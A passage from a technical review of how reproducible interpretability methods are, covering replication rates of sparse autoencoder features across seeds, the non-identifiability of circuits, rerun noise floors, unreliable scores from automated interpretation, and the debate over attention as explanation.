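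When the pool of candidates is small, two runs can overlap heavily by chance. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) extracted circuits twice from the same model and compared the ten highest-ranked groups of edges. The overlap was 0.78 to 0.80, but at the sparsest checkpoints, random choices from the available candidates gave 0.75 to 0.77. The formula gives a similar figure for ten picks from a pool of about twelve. The order of the rankings agreed more than chance would predict, so the runs shared some information that the overlap barely reflected.

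Readers need both the overlap and its chance baseline, because a multiple of chance can also mislead on its own. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits for the indirect object task overlapped by 0.53 across seeds, which was 205 times chance. Circuits for grammatical agreement overlapped more, by 0.68, but this was only 59 times chance because chance overlap was higher.

For small sets, researchers can calculate the probability of a chance overlap exactly, as *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) does for lists of ten attention heads. Two random lists from GPT-2 small's 144 heads would share 0.7 heads on average, and would share four or more about twice in a thousand tries. Four shared heads give a Jaccard overlap of only 0.25, but that would still be strong evidence of agreement.

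### What a low rate can mean

A low replication rate may reflect noise. If so, more data or longer training should raise it. Consistent with this, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs they trained for longer.

But two runs can also describe the same space in different coordinates. Suppose one SAE learns three perpendicular directions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. These are also perpendicular and span the same space. Yet no cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so the replication rate at a threshold of 0.7 is zero.

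Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the instability in SAEs is of this kind. They trained a classifier to pick out one SAE's unstable features from their directions alone, and it worked almost as well on an SAE trained with another seed. So unstable features occupy similar regions of the activation space in different runs, even though the individual directions change. The effective dimension of these regions is about 60% of that of the full space. Any subspace that large would capture about 60% of the variance of random directions, so subspace overlap should also be compared with a chance level.

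A low rate can also result from non-identifiability, which means that more than one explanation fits equally well. Méloux and colleagues showed how many there can be using toy networks. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates without contradicting the neurons' activity, and found an average of about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 altogether.

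They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR. One computes "A or B, but not both", and the other "A without B, or B without A". By intervening on the neurons, they found 159 ways to locate one of these algorithms in the network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Some of these explanations may differ only in components that hardly matter, so the counts probably overstate the number of distinct explanations. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, though the decline stopped being significant beyond four functions.

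Language models compute far more than XOR, which might leave less room for alternatives, but they also have far more components. Nobody can enumerate their circuits. Méloux and colleagues came closest with a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, finding 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

If a tool picked one of the 85 XOR circuits at random, two runs would return the same circuit only about 1% of the time, even though every circuit would be perfectly faithful. More data of the same kind wouldn't raise that rate. Testing each run's circuit on fresh examples could distinguish this case from noise. Circuits that differ because of noise should lose faithfulness on those examples, while equally good alternatives should not.

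### When the networks really differ

A low replication rate across model seeds may be correct. For *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Each had two layers, numbered 0 and 1, with one attention head per layer. In their main models, the head in layer 1 attends from each closing bracket to the opening bracket it must match. On harder versions of the task, blocking that connection reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random connection reduced it by 0.014.

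A network trained from one additional seed reached similar accuracy with a different circuit, in which the head in layer 0 had specialised instead, so a tool would be right to report different circuits for the two networks.

The team saw a similar result in a language task, where the network had to match a verb to its subject. All four seeds were over 99% accurate. In three of them, blocking attention from the verb to the subject in layer 1 reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, some of the information travelled through layer 0, and accuracy collapsed only when the researchers blocked both layers. The claim that the network depends on layer 1 alone therefore replicated in three of four seeds, with a Wilson interval of 0.30 to 0.95. The broader claim that it depends on attention to the subject replicated in all four. Researchers can raise a replication rate by making the claim less specific,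 so the rate means little without the exact wording of the claim.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested whether an explanation of one network predicts what happens in another. The networks had two layers and about 104,000 parameters, and tracked nested brackets. McCann measured how much each of ten components mattered in one network, matched them with components in four others, and used the measurements to predict how much those components mattered. Although the networks behaved almost identically, the correlations between predicted and real effects were only 0.52 to 0.69, below the target of 0.99 set in advance.

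An SAE from the first network also reconstructed the other networks' activations worse than always predicting the average would. After McCann applied one fitted rotation to each other network's activations, explained variance rose to between 0.976 and 0.990, close to the SAE's score on its own network. McCann concludes that the networks compute the same function in rotated coordinates.

Good reconstruction by the SAE doesn't prove that the two networks' features match, because the same SAE scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the right mean and covariance. In a more direct test of when individual features were active, correlations between the two networks were 0.27 to 0.74 after rotation, compared with at least 0.96 within one network. Rotation also can't explain the failed predictions, because removing a head does the same damage whatever coordinates are used to describe the activations.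 Either the networks distribute the computation differently across their components, or the procedure matched the wrong components.

### When two networks share an interpretation

Researchers need another definition of "the same explanation" if identical behaviour is too weak a standard and identical components too strict. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose one based on implementations. An implementation of an interpretation is any network that the interpretation describes faithfully. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

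Two interpretations are ε-approximately equivalent if every network in either one's set of implementations is less than a chosen distance ε from the nearest network in the other's set. The level of detail must also be fixed, because "the network computes its output" fits every network, so at that level all interpretations are equivalent.

Nobody can list all the implementations of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate a score that they call congruity:

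1. Find each network's circuit and alter components outside it. The altered copy should still have the same interpretation.
2. Check whether the copy's activations are closer to those of its own original or to those of the other network. The distance depends on how well a linear map can convert one set of activations into the other.
3. Repeat with many copies of both networks. If the originals win about half the time, the two networks are indistinguishable and the score is near 1. If the originals always win, the score is 0.

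Sun and Toneva checked the method on networks with known interpretations. The task was to decide whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the numbers and two that count them, and produced 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected how similar the algorithms were.

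On the indirect object task, earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. However, computing the score requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so the score could change if circuit discovery finds a different circuit on each run.

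### Using reruns as a noise floor

Researchers often compare a model before and after fine-tuning and attribute every internal difference to the new training. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the difference would reappear if someone repeated the fine-tuning with another seed.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on examples of calling software functions. Before and after fine-tuning, they recorded which SAE features in layer 14 tended to be active together with which features in layer 22, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. They defined distance as 1 minus the Jaccard overlap between two sets of links. The fine-tuned models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the original, but models that differed only in the fine-tuning seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, more than half as far.

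The effect of this fine-tuning was still clearly larger than the noise, and the team found the same with Llama-3.1-8B. Models trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers were only at the edge of their own noise range, and models given light reinforcement learning improved at the task but were inside theirs. Chen and colleagues treat this as a failure to detect a change, since the range could hide a shift common to every run.

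The number of reruns limits how strong such evidence can be. If fine-tuning changed nothing beyond rerun noise, the original model would be like one more run, and with k reruns, any of the k + 1 models could be the odd one out. Even if every comparison with the original exceeds every distance between reruns, the p-value can't be guaranteed to fall below 1/(k + 1). With four reruns this bound is 0.2, however large the effect, and lowering it to 0.05 takes 19. The team later did 20, and all 20 were outside the range. This reasoning is approximate because the original model is the starting point for every run, not just another run.

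Hardware added variation that fixing the random seeds does not remove. Rebuilding the same set of links on a different type of GPU changed the set about as much as using a new fine-tuning seed did. Chen and colleagues saw an apparent trend with the length of preference training, but withdrew that finding after using the same type of GPU throughout.

A change larger than the noise floor shows that the activations changed reproducibly, but not that the computation changed. When the team disrupted features specific to the fine-tuned model's links, that model's output changed much more than when they disrupted random features. But when they disrupted features specific to the original model's links, the effect on the original model exceeded the effect on the fine-tuned one by less than expected, and the expected interaction reversed at two of the three link budgets they tried.

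### Why a high rate can mislead

Runs can agree because they share a bias. Archetypal SAEs build each dictionary entry from a fixed set of cluster centres in the data, and their developers reported unusually stable dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung found that every run had started from the same dictionary, so the distance between the runs' dictionaries was zero before training began.

When they gave archetypal SAEs different random starts, two runs on Pythia-160m ended about 0.35 apart in cosine distance, compared with 0.17 for ordinary SAEs. In a separate experiment, they gave ordinary SAEs the shared starting point, and these ended 0.112 apart, closer than the archetypal ones at 0.170. The shared start therefore explained the agreement between runs, at least in the few settings they tried. They recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training, because runs that start far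 apart should converge if the data determine the answer.

The same problem can arise unintentionally. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, had the same initial seed. They suspect this explains an earlier report of matching features in neighbouring layers.

Sometimes the method guarantees agreement. McCann's predictions of component effects within a single network had a correlation of 0.9996 with the measured effects, but the prediction formula is mathematically equal to the measurement apart from rounding error. Sharma and colleagues report that restoring the activations after layer 1 recovered the right answer perfectly for every seed. They note that this was guaranteed, because everything after that point is a fixed calculation.

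A deterministic tool has a tool-seed rate of 1. For example, a program could check the XOR network's circuits in a fixed order and return the first one that works. It would give the same answer every time, without showing that 84 others work equally well. Guided backpropagation is also reliable in this sense, even though it failed the random-weights test on photographs. A high replication rate is therefore more convincing if the same calculation on random networks gives a much lower one.

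## Sparse autoencoders retrained with a new seed

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different starting weights can share as few as 30% of their features or more than 90%. The overlap depends on the SAE's design, the network and layer the activations come from, and how researchers count matches.

### Shared features and orphans

Paulo and Belrose first compared two SAEs trained on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160m. Both had 32,768 dictionary entries and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens. The researchers paired the entries with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, running it once on the encoders and once on the decoders. Under the matching rule given in the previous section, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 entries, trained on an MLP in the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

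In the Pythia pair, the similarities formed two clusters. Shared features had a close counterpart, while "orphans" were matched only because the algorithm pairs every feature. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs to see whether the orphans would appear in other runs. If every feature had the same 58% chance of being absent from any other run, only about 1% of features would be absent from all eight. The actual figure was about 35%, so some features depend on the seed far more than others.

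Features that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average, as measured by detection scores on 200 passages each, but many orphans also scored well. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its nominal partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages. This pair isn't typical, because Paulo and Belrose chose it for the large difference in scores, but it shows that a single run can miss a feature people would recognise.

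The overlap between seeds also depends on the type of SAE. A ReLU SAE keeps every positive activation, but a penalty on total activity during training (the L1 penalty) pushes most activations to zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs trained with different seeds shared more features than TopK SAEs did, even with similar numbers of active features. This helps explain why earlier studies, which used smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, found more than 90% agreement.

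### Stable and unstable features in GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 64 of 16,384 entries active at a time. The mean replication rate was about 0.75. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Another table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for what looks like the same set-up, so the exact shares are uncertain.

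When the experiment was repeated on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply and most features were unstable across a wide range of cosine thresholds. Automated interpretability scores could still be high on the random network, so the replication rate detected a difference that those scores can miss.

Descriptions of unstable features often mention spelling, such as "wr" at the start of a word, while stable features more often respond to phrases and their function, such as "no longer" and similar negations. Among features with reasonably good descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in the descriptions of 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones. GPT-5 told the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

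To compare how much stable and unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the SAE's reconstruction. They measured how much explained variance was lost and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when given the damaged reconstruction. Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so the team removed four unstable features for every stable one. On average, this deleted about 1.6 times as many activations from the unstable group. Removing the stable features still did much more damage on both measures.

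Most of the SAE's contribution to reconstruction and prediction therefore comes from features that other runs would also find. These results are averages over ordinary text, so a few unstable features could still matter a lot on particular inputs.

### Unstable directions in a shared space

Unstable features share regions of activation space across runs. These regions have an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable features. The main directions among one run's unstable features also account for a second run's unstable features almost as well as the second run's own main directions do.

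Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this could happen with a synthetic example of 100 true features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty had unrestricted directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained on these activations recovered the 80 unrestricted features almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

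Many combinations of directions in a plane add up to the same point, so the sum doesn't determine which features produced it. The SAEs found the plane more reliably than expected by chance, but the directions they used to represent it differed from run to run.

This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it produces most of those in GPT-2. The plane takes up 2 of 32 dimensions, a much tighter restriction than in GPT-2, where unstable features spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that some unstable features may have other causes.

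### Why 30% and 75% can both be right

The two main figures measure nearly the same thing, because averaging the replication rate over all features gives the same number as averaging the share of matched features over all the other runs. The difference between them must come from the set-ups or from the rule for what counts as a match.

One-to-one matching explains little of the difference between the two teams' results. Each team tried the other's method of pairing features and found almost the same matches. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder directions to agree, which makes their rule stricter, but neither team measured the effect of that requirement separately.

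The settings of the SAE and the network matter more. These comparisons come from Gerasimov and colleagues, and use TopK SAEs except where the type itself changes:

| What changes | From → to | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer of GPT-2 | 4 → 10 | 34% → 48% | 22% → 3% |
| Model, at layer 7 | GPT-2 → Gemma-2-2B | 45% → 65% | 8% → 4% |
| Dictionary size, GPT-2 layer 7 | 16,384 → 65,536 | 45% → 43% | 8% → 5% |
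| Dictionary size, Pythia-160m layer 7 | 16,384 → 65,536 | 51% → 32% | 6% → 47% |
| Active entries, GPT-2 layer 7 | 32 → 80 | 62% → 50% | 5% → 12% |
| Type of SAE, GPT-2 layer 7 | TopK → ReLU | 52% → 81% | 10% → 0.3% |

Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries share fewer features across seeds. In the table, this effect is strong for Pythia but almost absent for GPT-2. They also found less agreement in larger models, yet the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B were more stable than those for GPT-2, a much smaller model. The Gemma dictionaries were far smaller than the one for Llama, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

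The closest comparison between the studies is on Pythia. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 57% of features at layer 7 were stable in a dictionary with 32,768 entries, the size Paulo and Belrose used. Since each stable feature reappeared at least 95% of the time, the mean reappearance rate across all features must be at least 54%, well above the earlier 42%. The gap may come from the encoder requirement, the training text, the number of active entries, or the difference between an MLP's output and the residual stream, but a larger model or dictionary can't explain it.

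Longer training increases overlap, so training length alone should have given Paulo and Belrose, who used 8 billion tokens, more overlap than Gerasimov and colleagues, who normally used 1 billion. Extra training doesn't eliminate the instability, though. In GPT-2, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% even after 10 billion tokens.

### What unstable features say about the network

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activation space, rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. If such a list existed and SAEs reliably found it, different runs should find the same features. The differences between runs could mean that no unique list exists, or that one exists and current SAEs fail to find it, and retraining alone can't show which is true.

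Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat the disagreement as a design problem. If every new run produces different features, researchers have to label them again, and any circuit built from the old ones becomes hard to check. They want developers to report consistency alongside reconstruction quality, and propose this measure:

consistency = (1/n) × sum of |cosine similarity| over the n matched pairs

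The pairing matches each feature in one SAE with a single feature in the other, maximizing total similarity. TopK SAEs with 16,384 entries had an average similarity of 0.80 on layer 8 of Pythia-160m, which doesn't mean that 80% of features were shared. Common features agreed more closely than rare ones, averaging 0.96 for the most frequent group and 0.51 for the rarest. Closely matched features also had similar descriptions. A language model rated the similarity of descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 for the best-matched group and 1.7 for the worst, based on 20 pairs from each.

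Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs, while the other two studies found the reverse. Their average includes entries that rarely fire, and their ReLU SAEs had many of these. They also tuned each type of SAE for consistency, whereas the other studies compared types at similar sparsity. Either choice could have changed the order, so it isn't safe to conclude that TopK SAEs are generally more consistent.

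Song and colleagues base their case that consistency is achievable partly on a theorem about sparse codes. The theorem assumes the spark condition, which means that no two different combinations of up to k dictionary entries produce the same activation. If two dictionaries both meet this condition and perfectly reconstruct a sufficiently varied dataset with k active entries, they must be identical apart from the order and scale of their entries. Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards these conditions. In a simulation with 16 true features, the features learned with TopK had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for ReLU.

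The theorem doesn't guarantee that the SAEs researchers train will agree, because real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly and the theorem assumes an enormous dataset. That dataset has k × C(d, k)² examples, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from d. With 64 active entries out of 16,384, as in the GPT-2 experiment, that comes to about 10³⁶³. An SAE may need far fewer in practice. The simulation used 50,000 examples where the formula gives 940,800.

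The plane in Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic example violates the spark condition, because different directions in it can produce the same sum. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how often a network's real features are arranged this way.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) argues that such arrangements are common. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations for the days of the week form a loop, and colours form a curved surface. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changes the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests that the model uses these shapes.

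An SAE can represent a curved shape in two ways. A small group of entries can span the space that contains the shape, with all of them active to different degrees at each point. Or each entry can cover one part of the shape. If the shape represents the days of the week, one run might learn an entry for each day while another learns entries for overlapping parts of the week. Bhalla and colleagues find that real SAEs tend to mix the two ways. They suggest that different seeds can lead to different but equally valid descriptions of the same shape, in which case it would be better to compare groups of entries than single entries.

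The shared regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found fit this explanation. But it can't explain all SAE features, since about half of those in the GPT-2 experiment reappeared as nearly the same individual directions in almost every run.

Simulations by Song and colleagues give another reason not to treat disagreement between runs as error. When they gave an SAE 160 entries to represent 80 true features, it matched the true features with a score of 0.95, but two runs matched each other with a score of only 0.77. The runs differed because the spare entries could be used in different, acceptable ways.

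### Making dictionaries more stable

Most remedies restrict the solutions that training can reach, and the restriction often costs some reconstruction quality. Gerasimov and colleagues compared four types of SAE on GPT-2 with about 60 active entries each:

| Type of SAE | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |
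| HierarchicalTopK | 0.876 | 72% | 3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |

JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each entry. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well with either few or many active entries. SAEs with ordered latents apply a related idea to the whole dictionary. The first few entries must reconstruct the activation as well as they can, as must each longer list that starts with the same entries, so every entry has a definite place in the order. Matching ignores this order, so any gain in the replication rate has to come from the extra constraint on what the entries learn.

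Much of the reported stability of archetypal SAEs came from the shared starting dictionary described in the previous section. Their developers tested them on vision models, and Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction from them on text.

An ensemble uses several runs instead of constraining one. The simplest version joins the dictionaries together, which makes the result much larger. Gerasimov and colleagues kept the original size by selecting features:

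1. Train several SAEs with different seeds.
2. Put all their features in one pool, and drop any feature whose cosine with one already there is at least 0.7.
3. Estimate how often each remaining feature appears across the runs.
4. Build a new SAE from the 16,384 most frequent ones and train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. It did better on sparse probing (0.673 versus 0.656) and interpretability (0.850 versus 0.818), but slightly worse on two tests that remove selected entries (0.258 versus 0.269 and 0.090 versus 0.107). An SAE built from the least frequent features reconstructed worse than one that started from random weights and received the same brief training.

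This method selects features that recur, which partly guarantees high stability. A stricter test would build two pools from separate sets of seeds and compare the final dictionaries. The brief training also made some of the selected features less reproducible, which suggests that an SAE can improve its reconstruction by using directions that other runs don't share.

### Retraining one stage at a time

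Many tools combine an SAE with a second procedure, such as one that selects the features behind a particular prediction. Retraining both stages together can't show which one caused a change. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore retrained each stage separately in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*.

Their SAE describes a model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. Each of the SAE's 1,280 entries combines a few clinical measurements with particular periods in the patient's first 48 hours. For each patient, a separate selector picks the 64 entries that contribute most to the prediction.

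They first retrained the dictionary with five seeds and compared matched entries with a random baseline:

| Agreement between matched entries | Retrained dictionaries | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of measurement weights | 0.735 | 0.029 |
| Share at least two of their three main measurements | 82% | 0.8% |
| Similarity of timing within a patient | 0.731 | 0.398 |
| Correlation of total activity across patients | 0.361 | 0.083 |

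Agreement on timing is weaker evidence of replication than the similar agreement on measurement weights, because random candidates already reach 0.398 on timing. They score this high because the matching procedure selects the candidate with the most similar timing, and the baseline repeats that search. The low correlation across patients means that two entries can use the same measurements and still differ considerably in which patients activate them.

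The team then fixed the dictionary and retrained only the selector. For the same patient, two selectors' choices had a Jaccard overlap of 0.708, meaning they shared about 53 of their 64 entries. Random picks of 64 entries from 1,280 would have an overlap of 0.026, according to the chance formula in the previous section.

When Yeo and colleagues retrained both stages, agreement on the selected entries was 0.401, against 0.074 for the baseline. This score measures how well one run's ranking recovers the other's top 64, so it isn't directly comparable with the Jaccard overlap. Still, the selections were consistent when the dictionary stayed the same, which suggests much of the remaining variation comes from the dictionary.

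### When the interpretability score changes

A feature's interpretability score can also change when the feature itself doesn't. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tested this on SAEs for Pythia-160m and Apertus-8B, an open Swiss language model. The researchers scored about 250 features per experiment using simulation (OpenAI's original method), detection and fuzzing (the yes-or-no tests described earlier), and purity, which measures whether a feature's strongest activations come from passages that express the described concept.

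They changed one part of the procedure at a time and calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

"Within features" means the variation in one feature's score across repeats. An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and values below 0.5 usually count as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. The results for Pythia were:

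| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Passages drawn | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Scores can reasonably change somewhat between sources, because Wikipedia may contain little text that activates a feature for program code. But scores were also unreliable between two general collections of web text. Drawing new passages should affect scores even less, since each draw took ten at random from the 100 that activated the feature most. Yet for one feature, the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 across five draws, although the resulting descriptions were almost identical.

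Sampling noise can't fully explain the simulation results. The average score over roughly 240 features was −0.12 in one draw and 0.52 in another. If each feature had been sampled independently, most of the noise would have cancelled out and the averages would have differed by only a few hundredths. Something that affected many features at once must have changed between draws, and such a shift lowers the version of ICC used here. But the rankings were also unstable. For every score except fuzzing, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

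Detection has a simpler problem, which is that each feature's score depended on only about 20 passages, while Paulo and Belrose used 200. The average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in every draw, but individual scores were noisy. Averaging 14 draws would raise the reliability of detection from 0.18 to about 0.75, according to the standard formula for averaging repeated measurements, which assumes independent errors. This noise affects comparisons between large groups, such as stable and unstable features, less than it affects a list of the ten best features.

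The cause of a low score is also unclear. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failures of the SAE from failures of the model that writes the description. For example, an SAE entry may fire on unrelated passages, or the model may overlook a suffix or topic that the passages share. The system compares descriptions from three models using three scores, and a person judges selected cases. Agreement among the models is useful evidence, but they may all miss the same patterns.

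These problems make it risky to rank SAEs by scores from different papers. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, one SAE averaged 0.71 on simulation with mixed text from the Pile and 0.57 with program code. A reader who saw the two numbers in separate papers might conclude that one SAE was better. The type of SAE accounted for no more than 3% of the variation in any score, except for detection on Apertus, where its share was 15% and the source of the text accounted for 46%. (The paper's main text gives somewhat different percentages.)

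Even when every SAE uses the same text and settings, the choice of score can affect their ranking. With everything else fixed, the largest gap on Pythia was between a standard ReLU SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The Matryoshka SAE scored 0.44 standard deviations lower on simulation, 0.10 lower on purity and about the same on fuzzing.

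## Judging tools that read attention patterns

An attention head's weights for each token add up to 1. Some tools display these weights as a heat map over the text. Others reduce them to a label for the head, such as "previous token" for a head that mostly attends to the previous token. Another label is "induction", for a head that helps continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" has just appeared again, the induction head attends to "B".

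Attention weights are exact, so a heat map of them accurately shows where a head attends. Researchers go beyond what the map shows when they conclude that a heavily weighted token mattered to the prediction, that the head does a particular job, or that other networks contain a similar head. Each of these claims needs a different kind of evidence.

### The debate over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the claim about tokens on classifiers of a type that preceded today's language models. Their main model reads a text in both directions and computes a vector h for each word. A single attention layer then gives each word a weight α, and the classifier sees only the weighted average:

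prediction = f(α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ)

If attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace used gradients and the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, so just over two-thirds of word pairs were in the same order in both rankings. On forum posts about hockey or baseball, it was 0.08 to 0.13. Gradients and deletion agreed with each other much better on nearly every dataset.

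Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to "waste". When they moved the attention to other words, chiefly "was", the model's score stayed at 0.01. For many texts, they found weights that differed from the originals almost as much as is mathematically possible but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. But when the model predicted from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

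The weights may often matter so little because each word's vector, h, also depends on the words around it, so information about "waste" can spread through the whole review. If every h were identical, changing the weights would not change the average. Consistent with this, τ rose to about 0.65 on film reviews in a simpler model, where each vector depends on only one word.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had adjusted the weights separately for each text, and no trained model had produced the resulting values. An average IMDb review has 179 words, which gave them 179 weights to adjust for a single output.

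Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the classifiers needed attention by forcing them to weight all words equally. On the hockey and baseball posts, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. The very weak correlations on those posts are therefore weak evidence about models that rely on attention. On the diabetes notes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

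They also trained eight more models with different random seeds to measure how much attention weights vary anyway. On short sentences from film reviews, the weights hardly changed between seeds, which makes the large changes that Jain and Wallace achieved there more impressive. On notes from patients without diabetes, new seeds alone produced very different weights, so deliberately finding another set was less surprising. Still, if the highlighted words in heat maps of those notes depend on the seed, they don't show what any model would need to look at.

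Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to copy the original predictions while attending elsewhere. They succeeded, though these models' weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had set by hand. On IMDb, one such model scored 0.906, about the same as the original, with a divergence of 0.405 between the two sets of weights. (The maximum is 0.69.)

To compare the usefulness of the weights, they gave them to a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation. Its F1 scores were:

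| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Short film reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights pick out words that are informative by themselves, so they are not arbitrary. But the test can't show that the original model relied on those words. Suppose a model gathers the information about "waste" into the vector for "was" and attends to "was". Its weights would score poorly on this test even though they correctly show which vector the model uses.

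Despite their papers' opposing titles, the two teams ended up agreeing that very different attention weights can support the same prediction, so a heat map doesn't give the only possible reason for an output. They still disagreed about what an explanation is. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter considered a plausible account valuable too. Neither team showed whether high attention to a word generally causes the prediction.

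*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends using saliency methods to find which words mattered to a model's output, because researchers designed them for that purpose. These methods can also fail, as the tests on randomised image classifiers showed. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method for language models, attention-based scores and integrated gradients both often did poorly. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) described the debate as unlikely to end soon.

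The original experiments used one attention layer close to the output. Language models such as GPT-2 small have many attention layers, and later layers mix the information each head has moved, so the weights of any one head are even weaker evidence about which words determined the prediction.

### What a head label measures

Researchers also use attention patterns to describe the heads themselves. Xu (2026) uses a typical procedure in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. To find induction heads, Xu generates 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each containing a random pair "A B" and ending with another "A". A head's selectivity is its attention to "B" divided by a baseline for the other tokens. Xu calculates similar scores for five more patterns, including attention to the previous token and to the first token, and labels each head with its highest-scoring pattern if the score is at least 30.

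In Xu's formula, the baseline is the attention each token would get if the head spread its attention evenly. That would cap the score at 255 for these sequences, but some published scores are in the millions. The calculation must therefore have used the head's real attention to other tokens, which can be close to zero. With either baseline, a head needs to put only about 11 or 12% of its attention on a token to be labeled an "induction head", so most of its attention may go to other tokens.

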